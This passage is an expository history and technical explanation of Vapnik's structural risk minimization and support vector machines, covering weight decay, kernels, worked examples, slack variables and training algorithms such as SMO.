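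How fast this happens depends on how well the sets approximate the best function. Vapnik cites a result for functions of d inputs with s continuous derivatives, which guarantees only that the error of the best approximation by n sigmoid units shrinks like n^(−s/d). With two derivatives and 256 pixels as inputs, halving that error could take 2¹²⁸ times as many units. He concluded that fast convergence in many dimensions can be guaranteed only for very smooth functions.

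### SRM as a way to improve neural networks

Vapnik first offered SRM to neural-network researchers as a way to improve their networks. In his 1991 paper, he described three ways to arrange a network's functions in nested sets, and he thanked three colleagues, including Bottou and Jackel, for helping him make the ideas accessible to these researchers.

One way to build nested sets of functions with neural networks is to increase the number of units in a hidden layer. A larger network can reproduce any smaller one if its extra weights are set to zero. Practitioners were already comparing networks of different sizes by trial and error, and structural risk minimization (SRM) would give them a rule for choosing a size.

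Another is to keep the architecture and limit the size of the weights. Let ‖w‖² be the sum of the squared weights, and let each set contain the functions with ‖w‖ below some limit C, which rises from set to set. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, one can replace the limit with a penalty and minimise

E(w) + γ‖w‖²,

where a tighter limit corresponds to a larger γ. The slope of the penalty with respect to a single weight w is 2γw, so a step of gradient descent now changes that weight to

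w − ε(∂E/∂w + 2γw) = (1 − 2εγ)w − ε ∂E/∂w.

In weight decay, each training step shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction and then corrects it as before. A weight stays large only if reducing it would noticeably raise the training error. Vapnik described the method as well known, and he gave a theoretical reason for what network users were already doing.

Limiting the size of the weights, however, reduces capacity only when the size of the output matters as well as its sign. If a classifier is just the sign of w·x − b, halving all the weights and the threshold changes none of its answers, so a limit on ‖w‖ excludes no classifiers. The size of the output does matter in the squared error that backpropagation minimises. Small weights then keep the network's sigmoids near the middle of their range, where they are almost straight lines, so the network can compute only nearly linear functions.

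The last of the three blurs the network's input without changing the network. Heavy blurring makes many different pictures nearly identical, so the network can label them in fewer ways. Each reduction in blur gives a larger set of functions.

### The zip-code results of 1991

Vapnik illustrated the argument with a five-layer convolutional network trained on 9,709 digits and tested on 2,007. Ordinary backpropagation, which is plain ERM, gave a test error of 5.1%. Harris Drucker reduced it to 4.1% with double backpropagation, which includes a special form of weight decay. Patrice Simard reached 3.95% by smoothing the input. Bottou got the best result, 3.3%, with a local version of SRM. People misread about 2.5% of these digits.

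Local SRM looks for a separate function for each new picture x₀, one that predicts well near x₀. It counts only the training examples within some distance b of x₀, or gives distant ones less weight. With a small b, even a simple function can fit the neighbourhood well, but few examples are left and the confidence term is large. Increasing b brings in more examples and reduces the confidence term, but a simple function may then fit less well. The method therefore chooses b as well as the function. The k-nearest-neighbour rule is a similar but simpler method that uses a constant function near x₀.

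Vapnik thought it obvious from these results that "dramatic gains" required new principles and would not come from minor changes to algorithms. The results do suggest that controlling capacity helped this network. On 2,007 digits, an error rate of 5.1% is about 102 errors and 3.3% is about 66, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 4.1% and 3.95% is only about three errors.

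The baseline is less certain. Vapnik took the 5.1% from the 1989 paper by Le Cun and colleagues, but the figures in that paper give an error rate of about 4.6% on handwritten digits, apparently the same 2,007 digits. Compared with 4.6%, weight decay and smoothing each lowered the error rate by only about half a percentage point. The three better results were private communications, and Vapnik did not explain how his colleagues had chosen the amount of decay, the amount of blur or the size of the neighbourhood. If his colleagues chose these values by looking at the test errors, the results are too optimistic.

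More importantly, the experiment did not test the SRM rule. Vapnik reported no VC dimensions or confidence terms, so we cannot tell whether minimising the sum of the training error and the confidence term would have led to these networks. Someone who did not know the theory might have used weight decay and smoothing just as successfully.

### The argument of the 1995 book

In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995), Vapnik distinguished two ways to keep the sum of training error and confidence term low. The designer of a neural network fixes the confidence term by choosing the architecture, and training then minimises the training error. The support vector machine, Vapnik's rival to neural networks, keeps the training error fixed, for instance at zero, and minimises the confidence term. Vapnik had often heard at computer science conferences that "Complex theories do not work, simple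 algorithms do", and he wanted to show that this was wrong.

In much of the book, Vapnik argues against classical statistics. His main advice for anyone with limited data is to avoid solving a more general problem on the way to the one that matters. The classical way to separate two classes is to estimate the probability density of each and then compute the boundary from the two densities. If both are normal distributions, the boundary is a quadratic surface with d(d + 3)/2 coefficients, or 33,152 for a picture of 256 pixels, compared with only about 256 for a linear boundary. Calculating the quadratic boundary also involves inverting the estimated covariance matrices, which can greatly magnify small errors in them. Ronald Fisher, who invented the classical method, recommended a linear boundary even when the quadratic one was theoretically right.

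Density estimation can also fail completely. Suppose half the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and half from another normal distribution whose mean a and standard deviation σ we want to estimate by maximum likelihood. If we set a equal to the first data point and let σ go to zero, the density at that point grows without limit. The first distribution keeps the density at all the other points above a fixed positive value, so the likelihood has no maximum, however much data there is.

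The advice makes sense if the user only wants labels. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), in *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory*, accept that such a classifier contains no theory of the things it classifies, except that they belong to different classes. A doctor who needs the probability of a disease, rather than just a yes or no, still has to solve the harder problem.

Vapnik also objected to judging methods by how they behave as the sample grows without limit. In the 1970s statisticians fitted polynomials to noisy measurements by first estimating the degree of the true polynomial and then its coefficients. Experiments showed that with small samples, even when the true degree was known, a lower one often worked better because there was too little data to estimate all the coefficients well.

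Vapnik also criticized measuring complexity by counting parameters. Polynomials in one variable with m terms, when used as boundaries, have a VC dimension of at most 4m + 3, however high their powers. The functions sign(sin(ax)) have an infinite VC dimension with a single term, so counting terms would not distinguish them from one-term polynomials.

### The appeal to Popper

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it. Vapnik illustrated this with a tropical rainstorm followed by snow in New Jersey in July. According to meteorology this cannot happen, so such a day would refute meteorology, but an astrologer could always find something in the sky to explain it. Vapnik compared astrology to a set of functions that can give any labels to almost any sample. ERM will always find a perfect fit in such a set, so the fit is no evidence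 that the function will predict well.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved a result for less extreme cases. If the expected logarithm of the number of labellings the functions can produce, divided by the sample size ℓ, does not go to zero as ℓ grows, then some region of the input space with positive probability exists where the functions can fit almost any sample, whatever its labels. A learning machine can therefore be falsifiable for some inputs but not for others.

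The comparison helps to explain why a perfect fit can be worthless, but Corfield and colleagues showed that Popper's measure of falsifiability differs from the VC dimension. Popper's dimension is the largest number of observations such that no set of that size can refute the theory. The theory that a straight line separates two classes has a Popper dimension of 2, since three points in a row with the labels +, − and + refute it. The VC dimension of lines is 3, because it requires only that some set of three points can be separated however they are labelled. In a space of 256 dimensions, the Popper dimension is still 2, but the VC dimension is 257.

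Popper also thought that fewer parameters made a theory easier to refute, and he regarded sine curves as simple, although their VC dimension is infinite. Corfield and colleagues suggest that Popper may have been interested in a different activity. His scientist looks for an observation that will refute a theory, whereas Vapnik's learner receives a random sample and tries to estimate how often a rule will be wrong. Balduzzi later proved in *Falsifiable =⇒ Learnable* that theories which are falsifiable in a formal sense are also learnable, so the connection between falsifiability and learning does not depend on Popper's definitions.

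### How readers received the book

In a 1999 review, *A Useful Biased Estimator*, Shalizi called the book an excellent overview of one kind of statistical inference but had several complaints. Vapnik did not address what to do when the examples are not independent draws from one distribution, how hard the computations are, or how to choose and represent the set of functions. Shalizi thought these questions would be prominent in a general theory of learning. He also found the comparison with Popper odd and could not tell what "structure" the name SRM referred to.

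The word "structural" in structural risk minimization (SRM) refers to the nesting of the sets. The theory does not tell the user which nested sets to choose, though the choice matters a great deal in practice. If the good functions are only in the largest set, SRM will either miss them or offer a weak guarantee.

Shalizi was harshest about the history. He thought Vapnik believed that he and Chervonenkis had done everything important by the early 1970s, and that Vapnik seemed "almost hurt" that something as unanalytical as a neural network could work, sometimes better than his own machines. This is reasonably fair, since Vapnik wrote that almost ten years of research on neural networks "did not substantially advance the understanding of the essence of learning processes". Statistics journals were friendlier, at least in the extracts that the publisher of Vapnik's book chose to quote. A reviewer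 in *Metrika* warmly recommended the book in 2002.

### Bayesian inference and minimum description length

Other people had their own ways to choose between a close fit and a simple function. In Bayesian inference, the user starts with a prior, P(w), which gives the probability of each function before any data arrive, and then updates it. Suppose the outputs contain normal noise with variance σ². The most probable function after the update is the one that minimises

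(1/ℓ) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² − (2σ²/ℓ) ln P(w).

If the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the last term becomes (σ²/ℓτ²)‖w‖² plus a constant. This is weight decay again, with γ = σ²/ℓτ², so γ should be large when the data are noisy and the user expects small weights. Bayesians see their explicit assumptions as an advantage. They can also average the predictions of all functions, weighting each prediction by the probability of its function, and if the prior is right, no other method has a lower squared error on average. Vapnik accepted this but pointed out that the average is usually impossible to compute.

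Vapnik's main objection to the Bayesian approach was that it requires the true function to be in the set of candidates. If the set contains only polynomials and the true function is not one, the correct prior probability of every candidate is zero, and Bayes's formula cannot choose among them. Defenders replied that the method often works anyway. Vapnik explained this by saying that the person who picks the prior is then controlling capacity by hand. That may be true, but the person who picks the nested sets for SRM also relies on judgement. If that judgement is bad, the SRM guarantee still holds, although it may be too weak to be useful, whereas a badly chosen prior may make the Bayesian's probabilities wrong.

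The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, treats learning as data compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the ℓ inputs, and the sender wants to transmit the labels. Sending them one by one takes ℓ bits. If the two share a codebook of N classifiers, the sender can instead transmit one classifier's number and a list of its mistakes. The best classifier is the one that gives the shortest message. The principle's supporters like that it makes sense even if no true function exists.

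Vapnik proved that compression also limits the risk. If the message is K times as long as the original labels, then with a probability of at least 1 − η the risk is below

2(K ln 2 − (ln η)/ℓ).

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and a million classifiers, and the best one makes 100 mistakes. Specifying its number takes 20 bits and correcting its mistakes takes about 815, so K is about 0.084 and the risk is below 12% with 95% probability. Vapnik admired how little one needs to know to use this bound, because the size of the codebook and the number of errors matter only through K. But he derived it by loosening the bound behind SRM, so it can't be tighter than that one. He also thought it extremely hard to construct a good finite codebook for functions with continuous parameters.

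Bousquet, in *Remarks on Statistical Learning Theory*, was more relaxed about these disagreements. He thought description length suits a user who has a good coding scheme, and Gaussian processes, a Bayesian method, suit a user who has a sense of how the outputs for different inputs vary together. Otherwise, he considered the choice a matter of taste, flexibility and computing constraints.

### Why users turned to cross-validation

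The most important rival in practice was a much simpler method, in which the user keeps some of the labelled examples out of training, tests each candidate model on them and picks the one with the fewest errors. Cross-validation is a version that makes fuller use of the examples. It divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains each candidate ten times with a different part left out each time, and averages the errors on the parts left out. Its supporters can say that it estimates the error on new examples for the actual data and training procedure, without requiring anyone to work out a VC dimension.

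In the example with five sets, suppose the user trains on 8,000 examples and holds out 2,000. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, all five errors measured on the held-out examples are within 3.6 percentage points of the risks with 95% probability. The confidence terms in the table are larger, from 7 to 69 points, because the VC bound covers every function in each set, while the held-out examples are used to check only five functions that are already fixed. Sterkenburg notes in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that practitioners normally check a chosen function on an independent test set for this reason.

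Loose bounds do harm mainly because they can put the sets in the wrong order. Suppose the real gaps between training error and risk in the example are one fifth of the confidence terms. The function from S₂, which SRM picks, then has a risk of about 19%, while the one from S₄ has a risk of about 12%. SRM picks too simple a function because the confidence term is too large. Even at ℓ/h = 20, where Vapnik no longer considered a sample small, the term is about 0.48.

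Vapnik's bound for choosing the degree of a polynomial divides the training error by 1 − √A, where A grows with the VC dimension, and the bound is infinite if A is 1 or more. With 100 observations and a polynomial of degree 5, the proven constants make A about 5, so the bound is useless. In his experiments comparing ways to choose the degree, Vapnik used a smaller expression for A, which is about 0.22 in this case and multiplies the training error by 1.9. He reported that on small samples this often gave better results than the classical methods. It may well be a good rule, but the theorem does not guarantee it. In 1999 Vapnik listed better bounds among the goals of current research.

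Sterkenburg has recently defended SRM on different grounds. He argues that it justifies giving up some fit for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple, because the training error is a reliable guide to the risk only when capacity is limited. This is a good reason to use a penalty such as weight decay, but it does not determine how large γ should be, which users usually choose with held-out examples.

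## How does a support vector machine work?

In its simplest form, a support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier like the perceptron. The perceptron procedure stops at the first hyperplane that makes no mistakes on the training set, while an SVM looks for the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the hyperplane to the nearest training example. Vapnik preferred this hyperplane because his theory linked a larger margin to a lower capacity. The method became useful in practice with the addition of kernels, which let it draw curved boundaries, and slack variables, which let it tolerate errors in the training data. These parts were developed and combined over more than thirty years.

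### Two rival laboratories

Vapnik and Chervonenkis started working together on pattern recognition in Lerner's laboratory in autumn 1962. Mark Aizerman's laboratory at the same institute was already studying the subject. Gammerman and Vovk (2015), in *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography*, report that the institute's director let Lerner's laboratory work on it too because he wanted his laboratories to compete.

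Vapnik and Lerner's "generalized portrait" of 1963 treated each pattern as a point at distance 1 from the origin. The inner product of two such points, x·z = x₁z₁ + x₂z₂ + …, measures how similar they are. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they lie at right angles. The portrait of a class is a point φ that is more similar to every training example of the class than to any other example. Usually many points qualify. In *On a Class of Perceptrons* (1964), Vapnik and Chervonenkis chose the one whose smallest inner product with the examples of its own class is as large as possible. They proved that this point is unique and is a weighted sum of a few "extreme vectors", the examples whose inner product with φ equals that smallest value.

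Finding the weights requires only the inner products between pairs of training examples. This was convenient because the institute had only analogue computers, which were hard to feed with data. The researchers worked out the inner products by hand or with calculators and entered them by adjusting resistors. The 1964 paper includes a circuit whose equilibrium gives the weights. Digital computers arrived the same year, and Gammerman and Vovk think this formulation then lost much of its appeal for a few decades.

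The portrait treats the two classes differently because it describes only one of them. An SVM uses a symmetrical version, the optimal separating hyperplane, which lies as far as possible from both classes. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) dates this hyperplane to 1965, while the first publication that Gammerman and Vovk describe is from 1973. Boris Kozinets in Leningrad also invented it. *Early History of Machine Learning* (Fradkov, 2020) notes that in 1964 he published a simple algorithm that takes the examples one at a time and converges to the same hyperplane.

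Meanwhile, Aizerman's laboratory had found a way to draw curved boundaries. Because a perceptron adds yᵢxᵢ to its weights after each mistake, its output for a new input x is a sum of terms yᵢ(xᵢ·x), one for each training mistake. Aizerman's group replaced the inner product with a "potential function" K(xᵢ, x), which can be large near xᵢ and fall off with distance, like the potential around an electric charge. In *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964) proved that this procedure finishes after a finite number of corrections under a certain assumption about the boundary, and showed that Rosenblatt's perceptron is a special case. In *Chervonenkis's Recollections* (2015), Chervonenkis complains that the group cared only whether a method converged, not how fast.

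When the original inputs were unsuitable, Vapnik and Chervonenkis advised in their 1974 book, readers should compute features from them and construct the hyperplane in the space of those features. They already had a formulation that used only inner products, and their rivals had published a substitute for the inner product in 1964, but nobody in Moscow combined the two.

### Finding the largest margin

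Let the boundary be w·x + b = 0, with the threshold b now added instead of subtracted. The distance from an example x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/‖w‖. If we multiply w and b by the same positive number, the boundary stays where it is, so we can choose the scale that makes |w·x + b| equal to 1 for the nearest examples. The margin is then 1/‖w‖. (Some writers count the full width of the gap between the classes, 2/‖w‖.) The largest margin therefore belongs to the solution of this problem:

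minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

The factor ½ only simplifies the algebra. The constraints require outputs with an absolute value of at least 1, so the weights cannot shrink towards zero.

The next step is to give each constraint a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 and combine everything into one function:

L = ½‖w‖² − Σ αᵢ[yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − 1].

The solution is the point where L is lowest with respect to w and b and highest with respect to the multipliers. At that point, the slopes with respect to w and b are zero, which gives

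w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

If we put the first equation into L, the sum containing w becomes ‖w‖², and the second equation removes b. What remains is Σ αᵢ − ½‖w‖². Writing out ‖w‖² gives the dual problem:

maximise Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼ(xᵢ·xⱼ), subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0.

Most multipliers are usually zero. If an example lies farther from the boundary than the margin requires, the square bracket in L is positive, so any positive αᵢ would lower L. Since the solution maximizes L over the multipliers, αᵢ must be zero. Only examples exactly at the margin can have a positive αᵢ, and those that do are the support vectors. If we removed all the other examples and trained again, we would get the same boundary. In Cortes and Vapnik's experiment on 60,000 digits, each of the ten classifiers had between 989 and 2,765 support vectors, or 2% to 5% of the training set.

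For example, suppose the training data are two points on a line, 1 with the label +1 and 2 with the label −1. The condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 makes the two multipliers equal, and if we call their shared value α, the dual becomes 2α − ½α², which is highest at α = 2. So w = 2·1 − 2·2 = −2. Since the output at the point 1 must be +1, b = 3. The boundary is at 1.5 and the margin is ½. If we add a third point at 5 with the label −1, its output is −7, well past the required −1, so its multiplier is zero and the solution stays the same.

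In *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, Burges (1998) compares the boundary to a stiff sheet, with each support vector pushing on it from its own side with a force αᵢ. The condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 means that the forces balance, and the equation for w means that the sheet does not turn.

The training inputs appear in the dual only through the inner products xᵢ·xⱼ. The same is true when the trained classifier labels a new input x, because it computes the sign of

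f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b.

### How kernels entered

Isabelle Guyon was well placed to see the connection because she had tested potential functions, among other older methods, in Paris. She had also noticed minover, an algorithm that the physicists Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used to find separating planes with a large margin. Her first work on margins at Bell Labs followed minover. Guyon recalls that the SVM came about when Bernhard Boser decided to implement Vapnik's algorithm in the three months before the couple moved to Berkeley.

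The linear version worked well enough at first, and Vapnik suggested adding products of features, such as the darkness of one pixel times that of another. Guyon proposed using the potential functions instead. Vapnik resisted because the idea came from the competing team at his old institute, but Boser tried it anyway. Guyon dates the invention to 1991, and the three published it in 1992 in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*.

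Products of features quickly become unmanageable if one computes them all. A picture with 256 pixels has 183,181,376 different products of four pixel values, counting those that use a pixel more than once. A kernel avoids computing them. It is a function K(x, z) that equals the inner product Φ(x)·Φ(z), where Φ(x) is the longer list of features. With two inputs, for example,

(1 + x·z)² = 1 + 2x₁z₁ + 2x₂z₂ + x₁²z₁² + x₂²z₂² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂,

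which is the inner product of Φ(x) = (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂) and the same list for z. The left-hand side takes one inner product, one addition and one squaring. For all 183 million products of four pixels, K(x, z) = (x·z)⁴ needs one inner product of 256 numbers and then two squarings.

To train an SVM with a kernel, we replace every xᵢ·xⱼ in the dual with K(xᵢ, xⱼ). The classifier becomes the sign of

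f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

The boundary is a flat hyperplane in feature space but generally curved in input space. The vector w may have hundreds of millions of coordinates, but nobody has to write them down. Cortes and Vapnik used polynomials up to degree 7 on the postal digits, in a space of roughly 10¹⁶ dimensions. They found that training time depended on the number of support vectors, not the degree. The average number of support vectors per classifier rose only from 127 at degree 2 to 190 at degree 7.

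The other common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²).

The Gaussian kernel of two examples x and z is 1 when they are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The classifier is a sum of bumps centred on the support vectors, positive for one class and negative for the other. The user sets the width of the bumps, σ. With a very small σ, each example affects only its immediate surroundings, so the machine can fit any labels as long as no two examples are identical. With a large σ, the boundary becomes smoother. Older methods that used such bumps needed a separate way to choose their centres, but SVM training chooses the centres and the weights together.

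### What a kernel must satisfy

Not every function of two inputs is an inner product in some space of features. If K(x, z) = Φ(x)·Φ(z), then for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ‖Σ cᵢΦ(xᵢ)‖² ≥ 0,

because a squared length cannot be negative. The converse is also true. If K is symmetric and this sum is never negative, a suitable Φ exists. The version in the early SVM papers uses integrals instead of sums and comes from a theorem that James Mercer proved in 1909. According to the University of Bristol's *Further Reading*, Aizerman's group brought the theorem into machine learning, but nobody fully understood its possibilities until Boser and colleagues used it.

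Squared distance, K(x, z) = ‖x − z‖², fails the test. For two points a distance D apart, with c₁ = 1 and c₂ = −1, the sum is −2D². If the two points have opposite labels and equal multipliers α, the dual objective becomes 2α + α²D², which grows without limit as α increases, so training has no solution.

Powers of the inner product pass the test, and so does any convergent series of such powers with positive coefficients. The Gaussian kernel passes because we can write it as

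exp(−‖x‖²/2σ²) · exp(−‖z‖²/2σ²) · exp(x·z/σ²).

The last factor expands into a series containing every power of x·z with a positive coefficient. The first two factors only rescale Φ(x) and Φ(z). The Gaussian kernel therefore uses products of every degree in the inputs, and its feature space has infinitely many dimensions.

Boser and colleagues' method could also produce a kind of neural network. With K(x, z) = tanh(κx·z − δ), each support vector acts as a hidden unit with an S-shaped response, and training determines the number of units. But this function passes the test only for some values of κ and δ, as Vapnik first noticed in experiments. Burges adds that a function that fails the test may still work on a particular training set, although the method can then no longer be described as finding a hyperplane in a space of features.

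### Exclusive-or, worked in full

Exclusive-or is the standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve. It has two inputs, each +1 or −1. The label is −1 when their signs agree and +1 when they differ. The four possible pairs are the corners of a square, with the same label at opposite corners.

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | Label y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
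| C | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | +1 |

We use the kernel K(x, z) = (1 + x·z)². The inner product of any corner with itself is 2, so K = 3² = 9. Opposite corners have an inner product of −2, so K = (−1)² = 1. Neighbouring corners have an inner product of 0, so K = 1² = 1. The kernel matrix therefore has 9 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else.

Suppose for the moment that all four multipliers are positive. If we ignore the condition Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0, the dual is highest where its slope with respect to each multiplier is zero. For example A this means

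1 − (9α_A + α_B − α_C − α_D) = 0.

B's term has a plus sign because B has the same label as A, and the terms for C and D have minus signs because their labels differ from A's. The equations for the other three examples have the same form, so we try equal multipliers, which gives 8α = 1 and α = 1/8. These multipliers are positive, and they satisfy Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0 because two labels are +1 and two are −1. They therefore solve the full problem, and all four examples are support vectors.

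The decision function is

f(x) = ⅛[(1 + x₁ − x₂)² + (1 − x₁ + x₂)² − (1 + x₁ + x₂)² − (1 − x₁ − x₂)²] + b.

Because (1 + u)² + (1 − u)² = 2 + 2u², the first two squares add up to 2 + 2(x₁ − x₂)² and the last two to 2 + 2(x₁ + x₂)². The difference between the two sums is −8x₁x₂, so f(x) = −x₁x₂ + b. At A the output must be −1, which gives b = 0. The result is

f(x) = −x₁x₂.

This is −1 when the signs agree and +1 when they differ, as required.

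We can check the margin in the space of features. In w = Σ αᵢyᵢΦ(xᵢ), every coordinate cancels except the last, the one for √2x₁x₂, which is −1/√2. So ‖w‖ = 1/√2 and the margin is 1/‖w‖ = √2. This matches the geometry, because the last coordinate of Φ(x) is +√2 for A and B and −√2 for C and D, and the boundary is where that coordinate is zero. The machine uses only the product of the two inputs and gives no weight to the five features that do not help. That product was among the features from the start because we chose a kernel of degree 2, whereas a network with hidden units would have had to learn something equivalent.

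### Allowing for errors

The 1992 method required a hyperplane that made no mistakes on the training set. Such a hyperplane may not exist, and even if it does, one mislabelled example near the boundary can greatly change its orientation. Examples that strongly affect the boundary have a large αᵢ, so Boser and colleagues used these multipliers to find bad data. They listed the examples with the largest values and removed the meaningless and ambiguous digits among them. This cleaning requires either a person to look at the images or a rule for deciding which ones to discard.

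Cortes and Vapnik wanted a method that would work on any training set. The obvious approach is to find the hyperplane with the fewest training errors and then maximise the margin for the remaining examples. But minimising the number of errors is in general an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that is guaranteed to solve it quickly. They therefore measured how far each example falls short instead of counting errors. Every example gets a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0, and the problem becomes

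minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ.

If the slack ξᵢ is zero, the example is on the correct side of the boundary and at least as far from it as the margin. If ξᵢ is between 0 and 1, the example is on the correct side but too close, and if ξᵢ is above 1, it is on the wrong side. So the sum of the slacks is at least the number of training errors. The user chooses the constant C, which sets the weight given to reducing slack relative to widening the margin. Cortes and Vapnik gave this now standard version only in an appendix, and in their experiments they squared the sum of the slacks.

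In the dual, the only change is that each multiplier now has an upper limit:

0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

The multiplier αᵢ cannot exceed C. Increasing ξᵢ by a small amount adds C times that amount to the quantity being minimized, but it also relaxes a constraint, which subtracts αᵢ times that amount. If αᵢ were above C, increasing ξᵢ further would always lower the total. In Burges's mechanical picture, no single example can push on the sheet with a force greater than C. For the two points at 1 and 2, both multipliers were 2 without slack. With C = 1 they stop at 1, so w is −1 instead of −2, the margin doubles to 1, and both points lie inside it.

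Support vectors with αᵢ below C now lie exactly on the margin, while those with αᵢ = C usually lie inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. Cortes and Vapnik could not separate the postal digits with linear boundaries, and their linear classifiers misclassified an average of 34 training examples each. With polynomials of degree 2, only four training errors remained.

We can also eliminate the slacks. At the solution each ξᵢ is as small as its constraint allows, so ξᵢ = max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)). This expression is known as the hinge loss, because its graph is flat at zero and bends into a straight slope when yᵢf(xᵢ) falls below 1. Dividing the whole objective by Cℓ gives

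minimise (1/ℓ) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢf(xᵢ)) + γ‖w‖², with γ = 1/(2Cℓ).

The SVM's penalty on large weights has the same form as weight decay, so a linear SVM differs from a single network unit trained with weight decay mainly in its loss. The squared error penalises any output other than the exact label. An output of 3 for an example labelled +1 has a squared error of (3 − 1)² = 4, even though the classification is correct. The hinge loss is zero for every correctly classified example whose output lies beyond ±1, so these examples receive zero weight in the solution.

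### What users gained and what it cost

Training an SVM is a convex problem. A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph, so moving straight from a worse solution towards the best one brings an immediate improvement. Every local minimum is therefore a global minimum. Vapnik's complaints about neural networks included local minima and dependence on the starting weights, and an SVM has neither problem.

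Two people who train an SVM on the same data with the same settings should therefore get the same boundary, apart from rounding errors and some exceptional cases. The multipliers can still differ. Burges gives the example of four data points at the corners of a square, with the two on the right in one class and the two on the left in the other. Multipliers of ¼ for all four points produce the same vertical boundary as ½ for the top two and 0 for the bottom two.

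Users also had fewer decisions to make than with a neural network. They had to choose a kernel, its degree or width, and C, but not the number of hidden units, the starting weights, the step size or when to stop training. For problems with more than two classes, they usually trained one SVM for each class against all the others and picked the class with the largest output. Boser and colleagues reported that training on several thousand examples typically took a few minutes on a workstation for each boundary. Cortes and Vapnik found that even their slowest SVM trained faster than the convolutional network designed for the same digits.

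This advantage did not extend to very large samples. The dual has one multiplier for each training example, and the kernel matrix has one entry for each pair. For 60,000 digits this is 3.6 billion entries, or more than 14 gigabytes at four bytes each, far more than an ordinary 1990s workstation could hold. Doubling the number of examples quadruples the size of the matrix, and training time can grow even faster.

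Trained machines were also slow to use. Burges called SVMs "abysmally slow" at classifying new inputs, because the program must compare each input with every support vector. The ten classifiers that Cortes and Vapnik trained on 60,000 digits had 18,162 support vectors in total. If the classifiers shared no support vectors, classifying one 784-pixel digit would take about 14 million multiplications, compared with 7,840 for ten linear classifiers.

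The more fundamental limitation is that the user has to fix the kernel before training. An SVM learns how much weight to give each training example, but not how to measure the similarity between two pictures. In this respect it is closer to Rosenblatt's perceptron, which had fixed early layers and a trainable last unit, than to a network trained with backpropagation. If someone rearranged the pixels of every picture in the same random order, the standard kernels would give exactly the same results, because an inner product does not depend on the order of its terms. A convolutional network would do much worse, because it relies on which pixels are next to each other. Bottou and colleagues thought it remarkable that SVMs did so well on digits without any knowledge of geometry. Cortes and Vapnik expected further gains from kernels designed for a particular problem, but designing them brings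 back some of the work that hidden layers were meant to remove.

### Training on larger samples

The early programs divided the data into chunks. They solved the problem for the first chunk, discarded everything except the support vectors, and added the examples from the next chunk that violated the margin. They repeated this until no violations remained. The machine that Vapnik and Chervonenkis described in 1964 worked in much the same way, keeping only its extreme vectors and adding any new example it got wrong.

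Chunking fails when there are too many support vectors for the computer's memory. In 1997 Edgar Osuna, Robert Freund and Federico Girosi avoided this problem by adjusting only some of the multipliers at a time and holding the others fixed, even those of support vectors. According to Burges, their method easily handled a problem with 110,000 examples and 100,000 support vectors.

John Platt of Microsoft Research took this idea to its limit in 1998 with sequential minimal optimisation (SMO), which adjusts just two multipliers at a time. Two is the minimum, because changing a single one would violate Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. With only two unknowns, a formula gives the best values directly, and the program needs no general-purpose optimisation software. Let Eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ be the current error on example i, and let

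D² = K(x₁, x₁) + K(x₂, x₂) − 2K(x₁, x₂)

be the squared distance between the two chosen examples in the space of features. The new value of the second multiplier is

α₂ + y₂(E₁ − E₂)/D².

If this value would take either multiplier outside the range from 0 to C, the program stops at the limit. It then changes α₁ to keep Σ αᵢyᵢ at zero. For the points 1 and 2 on the line, if all values start at zero, E₁ = −1, E₂ = 1 and D² = 1. The formula gives α₂ = 2 and the zero-sum condition gives α₁ = 2, which solves the problem in one step.

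With more examples, SMO picks one that violates the conditions for a solution, pairs it with another that is likely to allow a large step, and repeats until no example violates the conditions by more than a small tolerance. It does not need to store the kernel matrix. In Platt's tests, SMO's training time grew between linearly and quadratically with the number of examples, while chunking's grew up to cubically. SMO was also short enough that people could program it themselves.

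In the late 1990s, Thorsten Joachims in Dortmund released SVMlight, a free program for training support vector machines. It adjusts a small group of multipliers at a time and temporarily sets aside those that seem to have settled at 0 or C. Joachims used it to classify texts, where each input may have tens of thousands of dimensions, one for each word, with most values equal to zero. In 2000, Chih-Chung Chang and Chih-Jen Lin at National Taiwan University released LIBSVM, also free, which uses a method similar to SMO and handles several classes automatically. A beginner's guide from the same group recommends scaling all inputs to a similar range, starting with the Gaussian kernel, and trying a grid of values for C and the kernel's width. It recommends choosing the best pair by cross-validation rather than by computing a generalisation bound.

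## Do the generalisation bounds explain why support vector machines work?

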